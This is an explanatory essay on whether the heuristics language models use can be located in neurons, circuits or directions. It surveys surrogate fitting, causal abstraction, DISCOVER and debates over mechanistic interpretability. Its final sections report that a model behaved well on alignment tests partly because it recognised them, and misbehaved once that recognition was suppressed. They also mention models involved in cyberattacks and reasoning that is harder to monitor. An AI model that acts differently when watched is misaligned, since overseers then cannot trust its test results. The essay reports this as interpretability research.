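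Larger models are sparser, in that they use a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but they still need more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so a person trying to follow everything that happens on one token would have far more to examine. The study measured only sparsity, so it doesn't contradict the finding that individual neurons have describable functions.

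### Interference between weights

Even if every neuron had a perfect label, researchers would still face a central obstacle to reading the network like a program, by looking up which parts connect to which. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe this obstacle in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. All the parts pass information through the running state, which has far fewer dimensions than there are parts, so their directions have to overlap. The overlap creates connections that serve no purpose.

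Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, demonstrated this in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million weights. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, but its running state has only 256 numbers. The direct connection from one token to another is

connection from A to B = (vector for A as input) · (vector for B as output)

With 4,096 vectors in 256 dimensions, these products can't all be zero where they should be. The largest connection from "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model can still complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" correctly after "IN", because its other parts outweigh this connection.

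Turner and colleagues scored each connection by its effect on the output, and by whether removing it would make predictions better or worse. Large connections sometimes made sense. For example, a feature for Chinese text most strongly promoted Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters. But both helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so size alone doesn't show which ones matter. The connections with the greatest effect on the output were overwhelmingly helpful.

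Writing out every connection separately turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million. Discarding the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 but still left almost 100 million. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing better units would help more than improving how connections are discarded.

They described this model's MLP with learned features rather than neurons, so the study doesn't compare the two. But the connection from "IN" to "utions" runs directly from input to output without involving either, so switching from features to neurons wouldn't remove it. The same problem could affect any neuron label based on the answers the neuron's vector promotes. For example, some of the senseless answers that Nikankin and colleagues' indirect heuristics promote could be interference.

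Neurons can be clean even when the running state has interference. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, predicts this combination for well-trained models that use their full capacity. Linsefors argues that the running state needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition in both would create too much noise. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use more capacity than the superposition in the neurons saved. If this is right, researchers can read neurons one at a time but can't read the connections between them directly from the weights.

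The studies by Arora and by Tigges largely avoid the problem because they measure effects on actual inputs, where a connection that does nothing gets a low score. But their circuits describe only what happened on the texts examined, while a heuristic is a general claim about many inputs, including untested ones.

### From a readable neuron to a located heuristic

A label such as "Texas" or "John" names a concept without describing what the model does with it, which is what a heuristic describes. To locate a heuristic, researchers have to find the parts of the model that detect when it applies, show how those parts change the answer, and predict which inputs will produce mistakes.

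Accurate labels for single neurons may not show which rule a model uses for subject-verb agreement. After "The secretary near the cars", a model with the correct rule would choose "has", while a model using the heuristic that the verb agrees with the nearest noun would choose "have". Both models could contain a neuron that detects singular nouns, which is active at "secretary", and one that detects plural nouns, which is active at "cars". The labels would be accurate and identical in both models, but the models would differ in which neuron influences the verb.

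Arora and colleagues also examined the connections between neurons. Starting with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons for agreement, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved the model's performance, and needed about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. A person could list the neurons that matter for agreement, but there are still far too many connections for a person to work out the rule from them.

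## How can a heuristic be explained without locating it?

Researchers can state and test a rule without knowing which neurons or attention heads carry it out. They can fit the rule to the model's answers, check it against changes made inside the network, or work out from the model's training which rules to expect.

### Fitting a simple formula to the answers

A surrogate model is a simple rule or formula fitted to predict what a network will answer. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) recounts how researchers in the 1990s extracted rules and decision trees from small networks. As networks grew, the lists of rules became too long to read. In the 2010s, methods such as LIME instead fitted a simple model to a network's decisions around a particular input.

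*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, a June 2026 study by Mutsumi Sasaki and colleagues, uses surrogates to choose between several candidate rules. The researchers asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". If r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units, the correct answer depends on

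margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 900 g against 2 kg, the number difference is log 900 − log 2, or 2.65 in base 10, and the unit difference is log 1 − log 1,000, or −3. These add up to a margin of −0.35, so 2 kg is heavier.

To tell whether 900 g or 2 kg is heavier, a model could convert both quantities to grams, or it could combine two heuristics. "Choose the bigger number" favours 900 g and "choose the bigger unit" favours 2 kg, so the answer depends on which rule has more weight. The rules conflict in the same way over 1,900 g and 1.2 kg, but there the quantity in grams is heavier, so a model that used only these two rules would get one of the two questions wrong.

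To test which account fits, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred the first answer to the second, using the average log-probability of each answer's tokens. They fitted a weighted sum of each set of cues to these preferences on 20,000 questions and tested it on 5,000 new ones. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base with metric units. The score, R², is the share of the variation that a surrogate predicts. It is negative when the surrogate does worse than always guessing the average. In the close calls, the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

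| Cues in the surrogate | Length, all | Length, close calls | Mass, all | Mass, close calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct margin | 0.690 | 0.022 | 0.512 | 0.016 |
| Both quantities in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 | 0.518 | 0.016 |
| Exact number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 | 0.553 | −0.005 |
| Which number and which unit is bigger | 0.817 | 0.763 | 0.724 | 0.723 |
| How much bigger, in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 | 0.736 | 0.742 |

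The close calls matter most because the models make their mistakes there. In one test, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but only 75 to 79% on close calls. On these, the correct margin predicts almost none of the variation in the model's preferences, while the two crude rules predict about three quarters of it.

A straight-line formula may understate how well the correct margin explains a model's confidence, which could level off as the gap between the quantities grows. The researchers therefore repeated the length test with more flexible surrogates. With an S-shaped curve, the correct margin did slightly better than the number and unit differences over all questions (0.827 against 0.816), but far worse on close calls (0.091 against 0.731). The evidence for heuristics therefore comes mainly from the close calls. Cues based on the first digit or the number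 of digits didn't explain the close calls either, scoring 0.186 at best.

The simplest surrogate, which uses only which number and which unit is bigger, failed when the researchers mixed metric and imperial lengths. It predicted the model's answers less well than the correct margin did (0.703 against 0.777), and neither was useful on close calls. One likely reason is that this surrogate treats a metre against a yard the same way as a kilometre against an inch, although a metre is only slightly longer than a yard. A surrogate that used coarse steps did better, scoring 0.851 overall and 0.303 on close calls.

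### A definition that doesn't mention neurons

Sasaki and colleagues call a comparison rule a heuristic if it disagrees with the correct rule on at least one possible input. They borrow the phrase "bag of heuristics" from Nikankin and colleagues, who defined heuristics by what individual neurons respond to. Defining heuristics from the task lets researchers list candidate rules, including the correct one, before they examine the network. But a cue may predict the answers well even if nothing inside the network computes it. Sasaki and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out exact calculation, and that a model may contain both heuristics and exact calculation.

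The exact number difference and the exact unit difference each also meet the definition of a heuristic on their own, but adding them with equal weights gives the correct margin. The successful surrogates are therefore heuristic because they are coarse, not merely because they treat numbers and units separately.

A surrogate predicts new answers only as long as the model keeps answering in the same way. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a related model that reasons in writing before answering, often converts the units. Given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and answered correctly. A surrogate fitted to immediate answers would probably predict too many mistakes for this model.

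### Testing an algorithm by intervention

Causal abstraction also starts from a proposed rule, but tests it inside the network. Méloux and colleagues ran this "what-then-where" search on logic gates. Here, the search uses intermediate values such as "number difference" and "unit difference".

Older versions of the method matched each value to its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can miss the right algorithm. Their example is a network with two hidden neurons that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1:

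h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = true if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

This network always answers correctly. Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ stores p. With p = 0 and q = 1, the researcher replaces h₁ with 0.60, its value when both inputs are 1. The algorithm gives "true", but the network's total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers "false". Neither neuron stores p, but the combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals p exactly. Changing the state along that direction raises the total to 1.88, and the network answers "true", matching the algorithm.

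Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. It leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only a rotation R, which re-expresses the state so that each value in the algorithm has its own set of dimensions. The intervention is

new state = R⁻¹(dimensions kept from R·h(original input) + dimensions taken from R·h(other input))

Training adjusts R until the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's. The method outputs the set of directions and the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. In the original version, researchers must choose how many dimensions each value gets, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns this number.

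Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. For example, A, A, B, B counts as true because the objects match in both pairs, and A, B, C, C counts as false because they match in only one. One candidate algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. When the researchers searched for groups of neurons that matched this algorithm, the best match they found was 60%, where chance is about 50%. DAS reached 100%. An alternative algorithm, which carries the identity of the first object forward, would also solve the task, but its match stayed close to chance.

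DAS partly locates a value, since researchers choose a layer and a position in the text. But within that layer, every neuron may contribute to the value, and the same neuron may contribute to several values. The explanation describes a direction and what it does, without assigning the rule to a neuron or a head.

### What the intervention found for quantities

Sasaki and colleagues used DAS to test whether models compare numbers and units separately. Suppose the question is "900 g or 2 kg". The experimenter takes the number difference from "8,000 mg or 3 kg" (3.43) and the unit difference from "5 g or 7 kg" (−3). The sum is 0.43, so if the algorithm is right, the model should now choose 900 g.

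With the same questions and target answers for each algorithm, Qwen3-4B-Base's answers matched this algorithm's in 89.1% of swaps. They matched in 80.8% for an algorithm that puts both quantities on a common scale, and in 77.7% for one that keeps all four numbers and units separate until the end. Using random rotations, or exchanging the dimensions learned for numbers with those learned for units, gave results near chance (50%). The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where all the necessary information has just become available.

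This is good evidence that the number and unit differences affect the answer, but weaker evidence for heuristics than it seems. The algorithm in this test adds the exact differences, so it would answer every ordinary question correctly and can't explain the mistakes that the surrogates predict. The common-scale algorithm also did far better than chance, so the model may represent converted quantities as well.

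An explanation can also score highly while mislabelling what the model represents. In a BERT model, Geiger and colleagues found directions that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split these directions into representations of the two words, which showed that the model had stored both words together and had not yet computed the relation between them.

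The method's results depend heavily on how flexible the matching function is. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation with flexible nonlinear functions and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, these can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights reached 100% agreement with an algorithm for the John-and-Mary task, which those models cannot do, because the matching function in effect performed the task itself.

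Restricting the match to rotations prevents this, but the restriction is justified only if networks store values along straight directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing such a value nonlinearly, though small networks have done so. Even with rotations, the match can reflect accidental structure in a network that is very large for its task. When Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on random networks, agreement stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

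### One formula for a distributed state

DAS looks for a few chosen values and leaves the rest of the state unexplained. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, try to replace the whole state with a formula. Their method, DISCOVER, treats an input as a set of elements, each with a role, such as "cats" as subject and "dogs" as object:

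state = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a vector for an element, each r is a vector for a role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b convert the result into the network's coordinates. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of formula for the Othello board.

The roles are needed because adding the word vectors without them would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same state. In a made-up example that leaves out the verb, let cats be (1, 2), dogs (3, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). The first sentence gives a grid with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), and the second gives one with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the order is preserved.

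The researchers choose the roles, fit the vectors to the network's states, and then run the network on the formula's output instead of its own states. They tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, on six tasks, including short calculations, syllogisms, predicting what a piece of code returns, and turning sentences into the passive. At every layer, they replaced the model's states for the variable parts of the input. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on all six tasks when the formula used roles suited to the task and let each token carry information about earlier ones.

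The formula also predicts the effect of edits. Replacing 3 with 8 in the model's representation of −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. The researchers also left out some combinations when fitting the formula, such as a certain word in a certain role. The formula still handled many of these combinations far better than chance in five of the six tasks; the exception was arithmetic.

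Some of these edits show how widely the information is spread. Changing which word or number was present usually worked almost as well when the researchers edited only that token's states. Changing a word's role, such as moving "polite" from the object to the subject, worked much less well unless they also edited the states of other tokens. A word's identity is therefore fairly localised in this model, while sentence structure is more distributed, but a short formula can describe both.

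However, the formula describes how the model arranges information, not the rule it then applies. Like the labels of single neurons, the formula could be the same for a model with the correct rule for verb agreement and one with the nearest-noun heuristic. Because it adds a separate term for each element, it can't represent a result that depends on two of them, such as 3 × −4. A model running on the formula has to compute that result afterwards.

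A formula that closely approximates a model may also leave out the cause of the model's mistakes, because they could come from the ways the model departs from the formula. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the state at its full stop. The decoder got 71% of complex sentences exactly right from GPT-OSS's real states, but 96% from the formula's approximations of them. The researchers take this as evidence that the network follows the formula only approximately.

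DISCOVER also needs a person to propose the roles, which is much easier for a short calculation than for ordinary text. The analysis of GPT-OSS took more than 3,000 GPU hours and covered only six narrow tasks.

### Predicting mistakes from the training task

Researchers can predict some heuristics without examining the network's states or a large sample of its answers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from the task a language model is trained to do, which is predicting the next word of internet text. They compare this to explaining an animal's abilities by its way of life. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year, remember locations better than related birds that depend less on stored food.

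A system trained to predict text should lean towards likely text, even in a task where likelihood is irrelevant. The researchers therefore predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and better when the correct output is a likely piece of text. They expected a smaller effect from the likelihood of the input. To test this, they compared versions of a task that differed mainly in one of these respects. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4, in per cent correct:

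| Task | What varied | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Output | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing a list of words | Output | 97 | 53 |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42 | 23 |
| Encoding a simple cipher | Input | 21 | 11 |

The ciphers shift every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though neither is harder to apply. GPT-4 correctly decoded the shift-13 version of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". It decoded the shift-12 version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but has little to do with the input.

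An example with invented numbers shows why this might happen. Suppose the coded letters favour the correct sentence over a rival by 20 to 1, but the rival is 50 times as common in ordinary text. A system that multiplies these ratios will rank the rival higher, by 50 to 20. The rule "prefer likely text" is a heuristic because it corrects many small decoding errors in normal messages but introduces errors in unusual ones.

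These figures are now out of date, but the same approach made useful predictions about the next models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested a preview of OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely outputs to 92% for the most likely. The effect of rare tasks was much weaker. It almost disappeared on the original tests but returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the same letter. On some rare tasks, o1 was as accurate as on common ones but used far more tokens.

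GPT-4o showed a similar pattern in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025). It decoded every message with a shift of 3, the well-known Caesar cipher, but only 80% with a shift of 6 and 68% with a shift of 9. It also did worse on nonsense words, as we would expect if it relied on likely text. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, found that automatically written instructions helped most with uncommon shifts. Some of the weakness on rare tasks therefore came from how the models approached them.

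Predictions of this kind cover untried tasks, which a surrogate fitted to one task can't do. But they usually give only the direction of an effect. Nobody could have predicted GPT-4's 13% accuracy, or which wrong sentence it would write, just from knowing that its training favoured likely text. McCoy and colleagues also warn that explanations by purpose can mislead, as they sometimes do in biology. Their analysis leaves out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and o1 shows that further training can weaken one predicted effect much more than another.

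A more direct test would measure the preference itself. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes giving models random letters and asking which shift produced them. Random letters contain no message, so every shift is equally plausible, and any consistent preference must come from the model.

Even measuring a preference well would not show how it affects the answer. In o1, the preference could act while the model writes out its reasoning or when the model chooses between several lines of reasoning. OpenAI showed users only the length of that reasoning, so the researchers could not tell which was happening.

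## Should the whole network be the unit of explanation?

Researchers who fit a formula to a model's answers may ignore the model's internal parts for convenience, or on principle, because they think the parts of such a complex system are the wrong place to look for an explanation. Neuroscientists have a similar debate about brains. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), the Harvard neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky recalls tracing signals from cell to cell to learn how the retina processes motion, and from one brain region to the next to learn how zebra finches sing. This approach worked well in both cases, but it has so far not explained many complex behaviours that involve the cortex. Ölveczky suggests that explaining them may require a new idea of what "understanding" means.

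But the retina and the cortex both consist of many connected neurons, so complexity alone doesn't determine whether explaining a system by its parts will work. Whether it works may also differ between heuristics within one language model, as it did for pronouns.

### Locating a part and explaining what it does

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that locating the parts that affect a behaviour isn't enough to explain it. They use a standard definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism consists of parts, their activities, and the way they are organised to produce the behaviour. They say that many interpretability studies stop at the parts, and may map a circuit without breaking it down into steps.

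Vilas and colleagues draw a comparison with research on speech. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but they understood each structure's role much better once they had worked out what steps the task might require. Vilas and colleagues therefore recommend studying a system at three levels: what it computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that algorithm. Findings at one level narrow what to look for at the others.

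They also warn against expecting a sufficiently detailed map to provide an explanation on its own. Projects to map all the connections in the brain were supposed to lead to explanations of mental abilities, but one critic they cite says these projects "overpromised and underdelivered". One reason is that a brain circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one step of an algorithm. Another is that researchers can't examine everything, so even those who claim to start without a theory need assumptions about which parts to study.

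This criticism is fair when an explanation only lists important neurons or heads. It applies less to the best work on arithmetic, in which researchers predicted which sums a knockout would damage and steered answers towards a chosen digit. One of Vilas and colleagues' examples is also weaker than it looks. They cite the finding by Hase and colleagues that locating a fact doesn't tell researchers where to edit it, and suggest that a fuller account of the mechanism might have predicted this. But the edits worked in almost every layer, so the experiment doesn't show that the original account of the located layers was wrong.

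The argument does not support treating the network as an indivisible whole. A description of the network's overall behaviour leaves out the parts, their activities and their organisation, so it is even further from being a mechanism. The argument does support flexibility about the size of the parts. For example, some neuroscientists who suspected that the brain has to cut speech into segments made progress by studying the rhythms of large groups of neurons and ignoring the detailed connections between them.

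### Explaining how the system works as a whole

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object to the usual practice of explaining a system piece by piece, which they call "divide and conquer" because researchers choose a separate method for each situation. LIME can show which features of an input affected one decision, and other methods can show an applicant what change would have led to a different decision. These explanations are useful, but they don't show how the system will behave in unfamiliar situations, which people need to know when safety is at stake.

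One example is CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. A method that identifies the important parts of an image would highlight the label, but wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict.

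Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers should study a network's functional organisation, meaning how its parts work together. They expect researchers to do this through decomposition, localisation and experiments on parts, and they count distributed representations as parts. An explanation of this kind can cover the whole network and still consist of claims about components, so it is not necessarily a whole-network explanation in the sense used here.

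The CLIP example supports a more modest conclusion than the one drawn from it. Explaining CLIP's mistake required one fact about one kind of neuron, not an account of the entire network. Someone who thought to put a label on an apple could also have discovered the mistake without looking inside the network. A complete account might also be too long to use. The rules of Go fit on a page, but people have long tried, with little success, to write down what strong players know. A trained network may be just as hard to summarise, whether researchers describe it neuron by neuron or at a higher level.

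### Where does a circuit end?

If researchers can't say which parts belong to a circuit, it is unclear what they have located. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, reached this problem by comparing training to evolution, with training selecting circuits much as natural selection selects organisms. The analogy's predictions differ greatly depending on what counts as a circuit, and the obvious definitions don't seem to be consistent. CarolusRenniusVitellius first regarded defining a circuit as a detail to settle later, but now considers it the main problem.

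Suppose, for illustration, that many neurons push towards the right answer, and each contributes 80% as much as the one before it. It takes 8 neurons to account for at least 80% of the total, 11 for 90%, and 14 for 95%. No gap separates the important neurons from the rest, so the size of the "circuit" depends on the percentage the researcher chooses. This problem arises even when everyone agrees on each neuron's contribution, so it is separate from the finding that repeated searches can return different circuits.

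In an essay, CarolusRenniusVitellius suggests grouping parts by whether training selects them together, but presents this possible solution as incomplete. BERT's word-matching heads, for example, served both the word-overlap shortcut and the correct rule, so by this standard the shortcut and the rule might be two uses of overlapping machinery rather than separate circuits.

Some claims about a circuit hold even when its boundary is vague. In the invented example, the first few neurons belong to the circuit at any reasonable cutoff, and researchers can test what those neurons do. Treating the whole network as the unit also requires choosing a boundary. When a model reasons in writing, it uses its earlier words to produce the next one, so its final answer depends on that text as well as on the weights. The answer also depends on how randomly the software chooses each token. Someone who wants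 to explain the whole must decide whether to include the text and the software's method of choosing tokens.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has only one correct division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and an activity that counts as a single step at one level has its own mechanism at the level below. None of these levels is the only real one. If the same is true of networks, a neuron, a group of neurons and a direction in the running state could each suit different purposes. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a division by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

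Choosing the unit of explanation to suit one's purpose is a sensible alternative to insisting on a single correct unit, but it can't justify every division of the network. If two explanations predict different outcomes for the same intervention, at least one is wrong, even if both have been useful. Whether Othello-GPT's local rules amount to an exact method also doesn't depend on anyone's purpose.

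Williams and colleagues also distinguish what a network represents from the internal thing that represents it, because researchers use the word "feature" for both. The same distinction is useful for heuristics, where it separates what information guides a model's answer from where that information is in the network. Researchers can determine whether a model uses the stereotype of a job without finding which heads carry the stereotype, but their success doesn't show that no particular heads carry it.

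### Two adders that agree below 1,000

The main objection to explaining a network purely by its behaviour is that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Imagine two programs that add whole numbers. One carries digits in the way children learn at school. Working from the right, it computes

digit in column i = last digit of (a_i + b_i + c_i)

carry into column i + 1 = 1 if a_i + b_i + c_i ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise

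where a_i and b_i are the digits of the two numbers in that column and c_i is the carry into it. The same two lines work for every column, so the program can add numbers of any length.

The other program uses stored rules and reads only the last three digits of each number. It has 100 rules for the last digit of the answer, such as "7 and 5 give 2". For the rest of the answer, it uses a table of 10,000 entries. Each entry covers one pair of leading parts and records whether the final digits add up to at least 10. For 347 + 415, the last digit is 2. The leading parts are 34 and 41, the final digits add up to 12, and the matching entry gives 76, so the program answers 762.

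Both programs correctly answer all 500,500 sums with a total below 1,000, so no test on those sums can distinguish them, and a surrogate model fitted to the answers would describe both equally well. But given 1,347 + 231, the program that carries digits returns 1,578, while the one with stored rules ignores the thousands digit and returns 578.

Someone who looked inside the programs could predict it, because one repeats a step for each column and the other uses a table that stops at 99. The difference would be harder to see in a neural network, because an exact parallel adder can also look like a bag of rules.

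A defender of behavioural explanations can correctly reply that one question with a four-digit number would have been enough, and much less work than taking a network apart. But the tester has to know that length matters. That is obvious in addition, but few people would have thought to stick a label on an apple.

Behaviour can also reveal more than a count of right answers suggests. Williams and colleagues reject the sharp division between behavioural and mechanistic research, partly because the pattern of a system's mistakes can point to a particular algorithm. Suppose each program develops a fault. If the program that carries stops passing on the carry from the units column, it will answer 752 for 347 + 415, and it will get every sum with such a carry wrong, including 222,750 of the sums below 1,000. One wrong entry in the other program's table will affect at most 55 sums. A tester who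 studied the mistakes could tell the programs apart without using a number above 1,000.

For this reason, Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and breakdowns as well as benchmark scores. Behavioural research can identify what needs explaining and rule out some mechanisms before anyone examines a neuron. For example, the surrogates for comparing quantities showed that the close comparisons needed explaining. The two adders therefore count against behavioural tests on a narrow range of inputs, but much less against behavioural research that looks for revealing mistakes.

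### Small local rules as the unit

Unlike whole-network explanations, the heuristics hypothesis, proposed in 2024, treats simple local rules as the basic unit for explaining all of a network's computation. For example, a rule might be "if there are dog ears and a dog snout, raise the score for 'dog'". Each layer contains several rules, and later layers use their results. The network handles new cases by combining its rules in ways that did not occur in training. "Heuristic" here means any simple learned function of this kind, even one that never gives a wrong answer, so the term covers more than the unreliable rules discussed so far.

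Under the hypothesis, the same answer can have several acceptable explanations. Each must match what the network does, include everything the network uses and nothing unnecessary, and be understandable to people, probably with help from AI. The most modest goal is to explain one run of a model on one input, which might involve between a thousand and a million rules, though this range is admittedly a guess. Researchers who achieved this might still not know what the model would do with a different input. For that they would need all the rules for a type of task, and ideally every rule in the model.

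McCoy and colleagues predicted GPT-4's mistakes on ciphers from the whole network's tendency towards likely text. The heuristics hypothesis instead predicts that researchers will find separate rules inside a model, such as one that turns A into B and another that turns B into C, and other parts that combine them. Both accounts could be true of the same model. The prediction about separate rules is riskier, because researchers could look for them and fail to find them.

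Distributed computation is the main difficulty for the hypothesis, a problem acknowledged in the proposal. Several parts of the network may together do what looks to a person like one thing, in which case no single part carries out the rule. The groups of neurons that add on number circles in Llama-3.1-8B come close to this.

The proposal also admits that some versions of it can't be proved wrong, because anything a network does can be broken down into enough small rules. Researchers can still test whether people will understand the resulting explanation. One critic pointed out that simple rules don't guarantee this. Every logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, but nobody could work out what the computer is doing from a list of all its gates. The critic suggested more precise claims that could be proved wrong, such as that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others.

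The circuits that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement had around 100 connections for each neuron, which gives some idea of how demanding a whole-network explanation would be. A heuristic might be a group of neurons with fewer connections to other groups, so this doesn't rule out explaining a network through its heuristics, but it does show that simple units are not enough. The evidence for simple rules may also be biased, because researchers can find simple rules most easily.

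### Are higher-level accounts more useful?

Some critics think researchers should spend less time on small parts, even if those parts have clear functions. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of work on mechanisms have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and they blame a flawed foundational assumption. Williams and colleagues take them to be accusing the field of reductionism, and reply that a mechanistic explanation need not treat the lowest level as the most important. This answers the charge against mechanistic explanation in general, but doesn't show that the field has chosen useful levels.

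Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes a field with rapid technical progress and a growing number of successes. Its researchers are still used to reactions ranging from scepticism to outright dismissal. The successes count against the claim that studying mechanisms has produced no insight. But they support localisation only when they depend on having found the right components, and many useful interventions work without this.

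Starting at a higher level also has risks. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI, helped to popularise the study of small circuits with examples from image models, such as a dog's head assembled from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. A 2023 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains that researchers might begin with such small pieces because a large network does so many computations that someone who starts with a plausible theory can easily find apparent support for it, even if it is wrong. The results on random networks show that this danger is real, but also that searches among small parts can produce false findings.

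Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved their technical scores, but found it hard to say what a better score meant for understanding a model. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't.

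The team's new approach follows the example of an experiment at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's internal state, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers needed access to the model's internals, because its behaviour on the tests had been misleading, but they didn't need a list of neurons or a full account of how it recognises a test. The experiment is good evidence that higher-level internal explanations are useful, and it counts against relying on behaviour alone.

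*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, but that such work isn't useless, need not stop, and might succeed with more time and investment. One reader objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. This disagreement is about how to choose research projects, and people could have it even if they agreed on everything about the inside of a network.

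*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains a similar change by Anthropic's team. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate incidents in which its models behaved badly, including cyberattacks on real systems. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" during the incident, and researchers may not need to trace every neuron to find out.

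These changes show what the two teams consider the best use of their time, but not whether heuristics are localised. A heuristic could be confined to ten known neurons and still be less urgent to study than a recent incident. Over the same period, other researchers have become more optimistic about studying small parts of a network. In October 2026, Cammarata argued for going back to rapid experiments on a network's own neurons and circuits, with AI agents doing much of the work.

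Anthropic's other main reason is that models' outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants better ways to monitor a model's internal activations. This requires researchers to find an internal signal that reliably shows what the model is doing, but it doesn't require every heuristic to have a precise location.
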